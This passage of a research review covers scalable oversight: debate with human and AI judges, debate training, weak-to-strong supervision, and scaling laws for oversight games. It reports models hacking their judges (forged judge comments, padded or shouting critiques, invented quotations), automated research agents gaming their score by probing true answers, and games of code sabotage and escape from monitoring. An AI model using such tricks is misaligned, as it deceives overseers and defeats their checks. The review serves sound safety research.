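Consultants corrected 41% of people's wrong answers, compared with 35% for debates. But consultants also talked people out of 44% of their right answers, compared with 11% for debates. Human judges did better with debate than with consultancy because they gave up fewer right answers, which fits the pattern Rahman and colleagues found with claims about COVID-19. Consultancy also raised people's confidence the most, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, without making them more accurate.

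Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, just short of statistical significance (p = .068). Three other commercial models showed no significant change. All three small open models became less accurate, but only Gemma-3-4B's drop, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant.

The human judges started at 41% accuracy and most of the models at 85% or more, so the models had far fewer wrong answers to correct and far more right answers to abandon. This could explain much of the contrast. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned right answers at almost exactly the same rate as people, about one in ten. If people had started at 85.3% and changed their minds at the rates in the table, their accuracy would also have fallen, to about 81.5%. At those rates, debate improves the accuracy of a group that starts below roughly 77% and reduces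 it for a group that starts above that.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because the few errors a well-informed judge makes are probably harder to correct. Claude Sonnet 4 did correct a smaller share of its errors than people did (18% against 35%), but it corrected five of only 28 errors, which is a very small sample. Starting accuracy also cannot explain why GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 did not, because they started within half a point of each other.

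In a second set of runs, Carro and colleagues lowered the AI judges' starting accuracy by instructing each one to hold either a true or a false general belief, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Average starting accuracy was then between 50% and 54%. From this lower start, debate clearly helped two of the five models, raising the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.3% to 60.1% and that of GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. The accuracy of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

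An average near 50% in these runs also combines two very different groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 91% of the time when given the true belief and 13% of the time when given the false one, and debate lowered its accuracy with the false belief to 8%. People who held the false belief improved from 20% to 44% after debate, although this subgroup was too small for a significant result. The models had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may have found these instructions contradictory. A model that sticks to a false belief because of its prompt is a doubtful substitute for a person who does not know the facts.

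The evidence is weak for Carro and colleagues' further claim that the benefit of debate carried over to related questions. In a separate group, participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% afterwards, which did not differ significantly from guessing (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues point out that this final score is nearly the same as that of people who answered the debated question. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 13 points worse on the related question to 15 points better, so the data are compatible with a large loss of benefit.

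Human and AI judges differed more sharply in groups. When the researchers combined the answers of three people who had read the same debate, weighting each answer by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. AI panels did not improve significantly under any voting rule, and seven judges were no better than three. In most of these panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. When copies discussed the case, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's view, and did so somewhat more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed models and personas, where it raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

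This limits what researchers can learn from easily repeated trials with one model. Thousands of verdicts give a precise estimate of how that model behaves, but they still come from only one overseer, so they are weak evidence about whether overseers in general can use a protocol. A different model might well have reversed the conclusion, as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 did here.

The experiment is also an imperfect test of oversight by less capable judges. Most of the commercial models were right more often than the human participants, even after debate had made some of the models less accurate, probably because their training data included the relevant facts. Carro and colleagues add that these models may have been too close to the debater in ability. The models' results are evidence about persuading a judge that already knows most of the answers, whereas a supervisor of a superhuman system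 would often not know them.

### Training against the judge

None of the judges in these comparisons had to deal with a model that was learning from their verdicts. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge did. They used mathematics problems similar to those in an American school competition, and each round of training worked as follows:

1. The policy, meaning the model in training, receives a problem and plays a solver called Alice. It was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. It reasons privately and then writes a solution.
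2. The same model, with a different prompt, plays a critic called Bob, who reads Alice's solution and writes a critique.
3. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the problem, the solution and the critique, but not the private reasoning. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward, r, is the share of votes in Alice's favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If Alice gets six of the eight votes, the rewards are 0.75 and 0.25.
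5. Training makes highly rewarded solutions and critiques more likely. The judge is frozen, meaning that it never learns from any of this.

The researchers used true answers only to measure progress. The policy initially solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but it soon overtook the judge. After training, a developer would keep only Alice's first solution, so Kenton and colleagues don't require Bob to be honest. They compare Bob to a lawyer who argues one side as hard as possible, and they judge the debate by whether it leads Alice to produce correct and well-behaved solutions.

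Debate raised peak accuracy only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% when using true answers. The published statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because the analysis treated several attempts at the same problem as independent. It also pooled four debate runs with different critique limits or prompts, and had only one run with true answers.

The more important difference is that accuracy with debate stayed close to its peak instead of declining afterward. This matters because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

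In the runs without a critic, Alice learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues did not see Alice use these tricks late in debate training, although Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

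Debate moved some of the hacking from Alice to Bob. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy collapsed. The main runs therefore penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Even with these penalties, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice's solution contained a catastrophic flaw. Kenton and colleagues think that players will probably learn to hack the judge in debate training unless developers restrict them. They also acknowledge that a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error.

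The need for a word limit may also make the result harder to transfer to settings without an answer key. The researchers used their key to see that accuracy had collapsed, and could use it again to confirm that the limit had fixed the problem. Bowman and colleagues would call this revising the protocol in the outer loop. Without true answers, a developer might still notice that critiques were getting longer and that the critic nearly always won, but it would be much harder to tell whether a word limit had stopped the hacking or only made it less obvious.

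In another set of runs, the judge was weakened by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge very quickly. A critique slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to the critique slowed it further, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a critique alone. But before Alice's reply was added, Bob routinely invented quotations from her solution, and the judge often believed them.

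### Why another experiment found more hacking

Another team trained debaters in 2026 with a similar design and got a less encouraging result. The solver's accuracy rose and, with a weak judge, ended higher than without debate. But the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. When the debate had several turns, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply.

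Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the tasks and models. The other team used easier problems, most of which its model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this led the team to cut the model's reasoning short so that it had something left to learn. Their own model had to learn both to solve the problems and to find errors in solutions.

This may be part of the explanation, but the tight word limit is a simpler and likely reason for the better result. In preliminary runs, Kenton and colleagues used the harder problems and the stronger models, and the critic still took over when its critiques had no length limit. The strength of the judge probably mattered too. The other team's weak judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was much smaller than the model in training, and the same problem developed more slowly with a stronger judge.

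Giving the critic the last word cannot explain the difference by itself, because Bob also spoke last in the main runs by Kenton and colleagues. Nobody has yet varied the problems, the judge and the critique limit separately, so it is unclear how much each matters. The other team's published curves also come from a single run of each protocol.

### Fixed answers and trained models

Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that they used a judge's accuracy on finished debates as a proxy for how useful the judge would be in training. Most debate experiments use the same proxy, including those by Elasky and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues. The training results suggest several ways this proxy can mislead.

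A critic that is honest in a test may not remain honest in training. Elasky and colleagues tested whether critics could tell right solutions from wrong ones, and the critics were free to agree with the proposer. In the main runs by Kenton and colleagues, the standard instructions told the critic, Bob, to act as an honest broker and confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward of 1 − r favored only verdicts against the proposer, Alice. A developer who had confirmed before training that the critic's opinion was more reliable than the judge's could not have relied on that result afterward, because the critic no longer gave that opinion.

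A critic may know the right answer and still fail to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained the critic, Bob, separately with true answers. Bob learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade.

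Some methods that seemed promising also did badly under training. The model learned to hack comparisons between two solutions faster than verdicts on single solutions, even though a correct solution might be expected to help the judge by exposing the faults of an incorrect one. In preliminary runs, an untrained critic gave no improvement over having no critic, although Elasky and colleagues found that untrained critics could help a great deal with fixed solutions. The two studies used different tasks and models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that critics that help with fixed solutions may not help under training.

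The proxy can also make a protocol look worse than it is. In the other team's experiment, the solver kept improving while the judge's verdicts became less accurate. This can happen because training depends on the difference in reward between good and bad attempts. Suppose that 70% of a model's solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them is right 70% of the time, but every attempt earns the same reward, so the model learns nothing. A harsh judge that accepts 20% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones is right only about 43% of the time, but the model can learn from it because correct solutions are four times as likely as wrong ones to earn a reward. An experiment that reported only accuracy would rank the first judge higher.

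Training can also remove misbehaviour that researchers build into an experiment. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, as many experiments without training do. Alice obeyed at first, and once even wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. But correct solutions won the judge's votes more easily, so Alice learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A tendency to mislead that developed because it was rewarded would probably be harder to remove, and we can learn little about it from experiments that instruct a model to lie.

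Researchers can apply some of this pressure without the expense of training by having a model write many solutions, keeping the one the judge rates highest, and checking whether the chosen solutions become less accurate as the number of candidates grows. Kenton and colleagues report that one team tried this and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the most successful critiques added little. The method can find only tricks that the model already uses occasionally, whereas training can gradually build up a trick from behaviour that was very rare at the start.

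Tricks for fooling a judge may also transfer to new problems more easily than real skills do. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, the model trained on true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while the model trained on the judge's verdicts lost less of its reward on them. They suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, but that each problem may need different mathematics. If so, training on a few tasks where the judge can be fooled could teach a model to mislead its overseer on many others.

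All this evidence on training comes from a few runs on mathematics problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective fields an AI judge may be much worse at telling a persuasive argument from a sound one. They also note that their judge and policy had similar designs and training data, and that the gap between a person and a superhuman system could produce different failures. Their policy began at about the judge's level and was never far ahead of it. Researchers would have to repeat such experiments with many combinations of stronger and weaker models to find out whether debate would keep working as the gap widened.

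## Tests across model sizes and capability gaps

A single experiment tests one capability gap, the difference in ability between the system and its overseer. Researchers can repeat the experiment with models of many sizes to see what happens as the gap widens. Most of this work uses weak-to-strong supervision, because it requires only a weak model, a strong model and questions with known answers.

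### Weak labels and larger students

Burns and colleagues ran the first large set of these tests in 2023, on a series of models related to GPT-4. Training the largest took roughly ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. The weak model, or supervisor, labelled examples for the strong model, or student. The tests covered 22 language tasks (such as judging whether a review is positive), a set of chess puzzles, and reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of several ChatGPT answers people preferred.

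Students almost always did better than their supervisors, but a wider gap had different effects in different tasks:

| Task | Typical PGR | Effect of a larger student with the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Above 0.2 even at very wide gaps, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess puzzles | Above 0.4 at small gaps, near 0 with the smallest supervisors | PGR fell |
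| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | PGR stayed low |

Oversight improved as systems got stronger on language tasks but worsened in chess, so a researcher's prediction would have depended on which of the two they tested. Results were worst on reward modelling, the task most like real oversight, since developers use reward models to train their assistants.

Even a constant PGR would not mean constant reliability, because PGR is a fraction of the gap between supervisor and student, and that gap grows as students get stronger. Suppose a supervisor scores 60% and a student could reach 80% if trained on correct answers. At a PGR of 0.5, the student scores 70%, 10 points short of what it could reach. If a stronger student could reach 98%, the same PGR gives 79%, 19 points short.

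The best training method also depended on the gap between supervisor and student. Burns and colleagues tried adding a "confidence loss", a term that rewards the student for keeping its own predictions when they conflict with the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. Anyone who had tried it only at small gaps would probably have discarded it.

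In another method, bootstrapping, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which labels examples for the next, and so on up to the student. This helped a good deal in chess, where training had worked better across small gaps than large ones, and accuracy kept rising with the size of the student instead of levelling off. Bootstrapping helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

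When the capability gap was wide, students often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on language tasks by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires the true answers. Burns and colleagues reason that with unlimited data a student would copy its supervisor exactly, which would give a PGR of 0. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) points to large experiments in which adding more labels from the teacher eventually eliminated the gain, even when the models differed greatly in capacity. So an experiment with a modest number of labels may overstate the gain a developer would get from a very large number.

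Later studies cast doubt on whether a single measure of the gap could predict the outcome. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger gains when the two models were closer in size. A student with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) improved more under a supervisor of its own size than under one with 1.5 billion. But pairing a 3-billion supervisor with a 7-billion student also gave larger gains than pairing a 1.5-billion supervisor with a 3-billion student, even though the size ratio was slightly larger, so something besides that ratio must have mattered.

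*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that the similarity between supervisor and student strongly predicted how much the student improved. Some of the improvement seemed to come from things the supervisor knew and the student did not. Two pairs of models with equal capability gaps could therefore get very different results, depending on how much their knowledge overlaps. On some tasks the student was more accurate than its supervisor before training, and training on the supervisor's labels made it worse. Superhuman systems would often start out more accurate than their human supervisors too.

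Supervisors may also have to judge things unlike anything they have seen. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, compare this to a radiologist reading scans from an unfamiliar machine. They trained a weak model on ordinary photographs, then had it label photographs that had been corrupted in one of 19 ways. For 11 of the 19 corruptions, a strong model trained on these labels was less accurate than the weak one. Ordinary weak-to-strong training had worked on familiar photographs, so the failures came from the unfamiliarity of the corrupted ones rather than the difference in ability between the models.

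Their remedy is to train several weak models and let the strong model learn how much weight to give each. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the most accurate weak model, without access to the true answers. This is encouraging, but the method depends on at least one weak model performing well on the new material.

### Two ways the tests may be too easy

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the superhuman case. Both could make their results look better than they should.

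A superhuman system may find it much easier to copy its supervisors' errors than the strong models in these experiments did. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and become very good at predicting what people will say. A system trained on human labels could therefore learn to predict what a person would say instead of what is true, and it would score well with its overseers without showing most of its ability. The strong models in the experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but this apparently favourable trend could reverse when the supervisors are people.

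The other difference is that the training data of present models already contains human answers to the test questions, or to very similar ones. For example, the language tasks included simple science questions, which people discuss at length online. A weak supervisor may only need to draw out answers that were in the student's training data. A superhuman system might learn its most advanced skills through trial and error, without any human-written examples, and those skills could be much harder to draw out.

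Burns and colleagues tried to check this with images. The student had learned from unlabelled pictures, and the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image-recognition program. The student still did much better than AlexNet. This suggests that weak labels can draw out abilities that a model did not acquire by reading human answers. But people easily recognise objects in photographs, so this skill is far from superhuman.

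The weak and strong models in these studies often differ only in size. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* acknowledges this about its own experiments and says future systems may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. Burns and colleagues suggested checking whether results stay similar when, say, eight-year-olds supervise the strongest available models. That test would again use human supervisors, who reason differently from the models, but it would be harder to run than an experiment with two models.

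### A method that did not carry over

In April 2026, Anthropic released *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which tested transfer more directly. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's own model. Each copy could propose methods, train models and read the others' findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, much like the task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

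Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method recovered nearly the whole gap, with a PGR of 0.97.

This score somewhat overstates how well the method works. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and got a PGR back each time, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Some trained models from many random starting points, kept the one that happened to score best, and built the next generation from it. Others worked out the true answers to individual questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not foreseen any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found others.

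A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents had not optimised for. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) applied two of the best methods to judging solutions in mathematics and programming, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The leading method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming, still about twice the human baseline. The second reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the programming results worse. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much poorer for programs than for mathematics.

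In both mathematics and programming, agents allowed to work on the task directly found shortcuts that had nothing to do with supervision. In mathematics, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was usually right. Methods that relied on such patterns also did well on a separate set of harder problems, because those problems had the same patterns. A developer who tested a protocol only on harder versions of the original task could therefore mistake a shortcut for transfer.

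The researchers then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The best version improved accuracy by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the technical post gives its PGR as 0.78. If the post is right, the method that scored 0.97 was not the one tried on Sonnet 4.

The method first prompts the untrained strong model, in several different wordings, to judge which of two answers is better. It then estimates how often the weak supervisor errs on each kind of example and combines the supervisor's and the strong model's judgments into a corrected label. The strong model's judgment gets more weight where the supervisor seems unreliable. The strong model trains on the corrected labels, and the procedure repeats twice with its improved judgments.

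With Sonnet 4, the strong model's initial preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge because they asked it to choose between A and B immediately. It might have shown clearer preferences if it could have reasoned first. This explanation is plausible and easy to test, but so was the one for the disappointing nerinetide trial, which the next trial did not support. Even if the explanation is right, the result still counts against the method, because the purpose of weak-to-strong supervision is to elicit a strong model's knowledge.

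This attempt doesn't show whether model size was the problem, because the data, the student and the training system all changed at once and the researchers tried only one method. They say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular datasets and models. A developer who had relied on the small-model PGR would have expected a large improvement and seen almost none.

### Methods that held on larger models

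A second Anthropic study, from August 2026, had a much better result. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude Opus 4.8 agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and inventing claims that a source does not support. The agents were limited to about 30 minutes of training on one processor and could not copy answers from a stronger model. An automatic check rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

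For each behaviour, the researchers then applied a leading method to a larger model, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original. The improvement held in all ten cases. For example, the method for deception came from a model with 2 billion parameters and also worked on a 9-billion-parameter model from the same family. Some of the other tests used models from a different family.

The most important difference between the studies is that methods in the April study had to get good results despite a weak model's often incorrect labels, while agents in the August study improved their methods against established safety tests. Applying a method to a larger model didn't put a less able overseer in charge of a more able system, because the tests stayed the same. The August study is therefore evidence that a training recipe can carry over to larger models when developers can measure the behaviour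 they want, but it doesn't show whether oversight carries over when they can't.

In August, each agent's method also had to do well on three to five benchmarks that tested the same behaviour in different ways, and it scored zero if any of them failed to improve. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise a single benchmark instead, the results did not generalise. The April agents had optimised a single dataset, which may explain part of the contrast with August. Designers of sandwiching experiments can act on this by using several benchmarks.

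The August result looks slightly better than it is because the researchers used the same benchmark, which the agents had never seen, both to choose which method to try on the larger model and to measure its success there. They also ran automated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, but didn't use those results to choose the method. The methods did better than no treatment in these conversations too, in almost every case and at both model sizes.

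In a final experiment, a weaker model did improve a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, training on the best dataset, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in the automated conversations. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

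This comes closer to what developers hope to do with superhuman systems, but the capability gap was tiny. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on a capability index that combines many benchmarks. Sonnet 5 could also see the results of the automated conversations after each attempt, so it didn't have to decide for itself whether the stronger model was behaving well. Anthropic warns that such tests are only a proxy for behaviour in real use. It also did not check whether the improvement would survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

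### Ratings for overseers and systems

None of these studies gives a formula for how oversight changes with the gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to derive one from Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the system wins. If the overseer has rating *O* and the system has rating *S*, then

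chance that the overseer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((S − O)/400))

Equal ratings give each side a 50% chance. An overseer 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model gets a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of different models. For each oversight game, it also gets one rating as overseer and another as system, calculated from its wins and losses against the other models. Engels and colleagues expect a game rating to stay flat while a model is too weak to play sensibly, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as the game allows. In a simple counting game with a known best strategy, the ratings roughly followed this pattern.

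They then fitted such curves to four games: a party game with a hidden traitor, debate, a search for sabotage in computer code, and a role-played attempt to escape from monitoring. From the curves they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the system's general rating were 400 points above the overseer's:

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Role that gains more from general ability |
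|---|---|---|
| Hidden traitor | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Sabotaged code | 10.0% | System |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% | Overseer |

The 51.7% win rate in Debate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random wins half of the debates. The win rates in the other games are much lower, but an overseer who acts at random almost never wins them.

The 400-point gap is also an extrapolation. The 14 models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, so the weakest and strongest were only 274 points apart. The estimates assume that the straight lines continue beyond this range. Much stronger models have since appeared, so researchers could now check this assumption.

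The reasons behind a curve also matter for extrapolation. In the code game, stronger models won more often as saboteurs only because they more often produced sabotage that worked. When sabotage did work, the overseer was no less likely to notice it if a stronger model had written it. The win rate should therefore stop rising when models nearly always produce working sabotage, unless by then they have also become better at hiding it. Fitting a line to the win rates would not predict either change.

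### Chains of overseers

The percentages in the table already include the benefit of a chain of overseers. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the target system. Bootstrapping in chess used the same idea. Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of success at each step and choose the number of steps that gives the highest product.

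Adding steps to a chain of overseers makes each step easier but adds another chance to fail. Extra steps can improve the overall odds if the game favours the overseer when both sides are equally able, but not otherwise. Suppose the target system is 400 points stronger than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to the rating in either role. If the overseer's role carries an advantage worth 400 points, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 58%, and four steps 52%. Without that advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

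The calculation rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that every model that passes a step becomes fully trustworthy. If a model passes but only appears to be aligned, every later step depends on a bad overseer, and the formula doesn't allow for this because it counts each step as either a success or a failure, with no unnoticed errors. The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Related models may share blind spots, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that this dependence could make errors accumulate or partly cancel. Developers would also need a suitable model at each intermediate level.

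The systems in these games misbehaved because Engels and colleagues told them to. The researchers would have preferred to train them to misbehave, but could not train many of the models. Their results are best read as an example of how to calculate the reliability of oversight, given realistic games and ratings. Engels and colleagues say much the same, and recommend applying the method to more realistic settings.

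### The gap or the overseer's own ability

The fitted curves also raise a problem for anyone who wants to summarise an experiment by its gap. Let the overseer's general rating be *x* and the system's be *x* + *g*, where *g* is the gap. On the straight part of the curves, the overseer's rating in the game is *a* + *mx* and the system's is *b* + *k*(*x* + *g*), where *m* and *k* are the slopes. The overseer's lead is then

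(a − b) + (m − k)x − kg

The middle term disappears only if the two slopes are equal. Otherwise, the same gap produces different success rates at different levels of ability. In an invented game with a − b = 400, m = 1, k = 1.5 and a gap of 100 points, an overseer at x = 0 has a lead of 250 points, and oversight succeeds 81% of the time. After both models gain 400 points of general ability, the gap is still 100, but the lead is only 50 points and oversight succeeds 57% of the time.

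The overseer's and the system's slopes differed in all four real games. The system's slope was steeper for sabotaged code, so a constant gap would become more dangerous as models improved, while in the other three games it would become safer. It is unknown whether either would happen above the level of human experts, but the curves give no reason to expect success to depend on the gap alone.

In the debate training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, weakening the judge made the model exploit it sooner. But that change also widened the capability gap between them, so the experiment could not show whether the weaker judge or the wider gap was responsible. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, Wang (2026) trained policies (the models being judged) in two sizes against judges of several sizes. Wang could then compare a pair with a large gap and a weak judge to a pair with a smaller gap and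 a better judge.

Before this training, the policy with 0.5 billion parameters solved 33% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the one with 1.5 billion solved 61%. The judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, read each solution without seeing the correct answer and rated how likely it was to be right. Wang measured a judge's ability by its AUC, the chance that it rates a random correct solution above a random wrong one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The study defines the gap as the judge's lead over the policy, calculated from the AUC and the policy's starting accuracy. Nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policies they judged, so a larger gap should be safer.

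To track hacking, Wang recorded how many additional wrong answers the judge came to accept. The "fooled fraction" is 0 if the judge accepts no more of them than at the start, and 1 if it accepts them all. Wang specified two comparisons in advance:

| | Pair 1: larger gap | Pair 1: smaller gap | Pair 2: larger gap | Pair 2: smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy / judge (billions of parameters) | 0.5 / 3 | 1.5 / 7 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 3 |
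| Judge's lead over the policy | 2.40 | 1.49 | 1.76 | 0.99 |
| Judge's AUC | 0.844 | 0.873 | 0.740 | 0.808 |
| Training steps until the fooled fraction reached 0.5 | 26 | 90 | 19 | 37 |
| Fooled fraction late in training | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

In both pairs, the judge with the higher AUC lasted longer and was fooled less in the end, even though it had the smaller lead. In the first pair, the 3-billion-parameter judge, with a lead of 2.40, failed about 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge, with a lead of 1.49. In the second, the judge with the larger lead failed nearly twice as fast. If the capability gap had determined how long a judge lasted, the judge with the larger lead should have lasted at least as long as the other in each pair.

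Wang examined answers that had fooled the judges, and most were fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, either a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. In one case, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Training raised the judges' approval but did not detectably improve the policies' accuracy on new problems. When the reward was based on true answers instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by about five points.

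Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, AUC was also better than the gap at predicting how badly a judge was eventually fooled. Its correlation with the late fooled fraction was −0.69, against −0.30 for the gap, and only the AUC correlation was clearly different from zero. But with so few combinations, all of small models, Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, either for how fast hacking set in or for how far it went. With only two policies, the gap is the judge's ability minus one of two fixed numbers, so it largely rises and falls with AUC. Each combination also had only two to four training runs.

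A judge's size predicted poorly how well it resisted being fooled. With the smaller policy, three judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from different developers ended with fooled fractions of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85. An experiment that matched the judge's size could therefore still give a very inaccurate estimate of the fooled fraction.

The study also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the system, the case that matters for superhuman oversight. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did. It was not fooled sooner than a larger judge with a similar AUC, so there was no sign that the gap mattered. But it came from a different model family, and the larger judge was fooled almost completely, which left little room for a worse result. Perhaps a judge's own ability is decisive until it can no longer follow the work, when the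 gap becomes decisive instead.

### What an experiment would have to match

If the capability gap between a system and its overseers alone determined how well oversight works, researchers could study superhuman systems with models of almost any strength. They would estimate how far the future system will be ahead of its overseers, then run the experiment with two current models equally far apart. Artificial sandwiching is easiest to defend in this case. Even then, researchers would need a common scale for people and machines, and size, computing power, Elo and accuracy can rank the same gaps differently.

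If the overseer's own ability matters more than the size of the capability gap, an experiment that matches the gap can give the wrong answer. A small judge may fail against a slightly stronger policy because it can't reliably check arithmetic, while an expert or a much better model would do well with a gap of the same size. Experiments with small models would then make oversight look less effective than it is. Researchers would do better to test the overseers that developers plan to use, and to vary the systems those overseers supervise.

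If the judge's accuracy decides how fast hacking sets in, that would be fairly good news, since developers can improve and test their judges before they train the next system. But a judge may be less accurate when the system it judges is more capable. Wang tested four judges with both policies, and all four had a lower AUC on the larger policy's solutions. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, it fell from 0.844 to 0.808. The stronger policy's mistakes were presumably harder to tell from its correct work.

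The system's own ability might also matter, regardless of the overseer's. Wang notes that earlier research found sudden jumps in how much agents exploited a badly specified reward as they became more capable, and that testing two small policies cannot rule out such a threshold. If there is one, an experiment could match both the overseer and the gap in a simple measure such as accuracy and still miss the behaviour that defeats oversight, because no available system is capable of it. Crossing more policies with more judges, including judges clearly weaker than the policy, would help tell these possibilities apart below the expert level. Above that level, researchers would still have to assume that no new threshold appears.

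## Arguments about oversight beyond expert level and what present systems show

Experiments with checkable tasks cannot rule out a threshold above expert level at which oversight fails, so some researchers have looked for a proof that oversight will keep working however capable the system becomes. Most of this theory concerns debate. It gives reason for optimism, but it relies on assumptions about the debaters, their arguments and the judge that a successful sandwiching experiment may not have tested.

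### Why a weak judge might be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, replace the human judge with a simple computer program that works quickly and never makes a mistake. They then ask which problems this judge can settle with different kinds of help. Computer scientists already had names for the resulting classes of problems:

| What the judge receives | What the judge can settle | Class |
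|---|---|---|
| Only the question | Problems it can solve alone | P |
| An answer from one adviser | Problems whose answers are easy to check, such as a sudoku | NP |
| An answer and one rebuttal | Problems in which a good answer must survive every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| A debate that may be longer for longer questions | Problems such as finding the best move in Go when the number of turns is limited | PSPACE |

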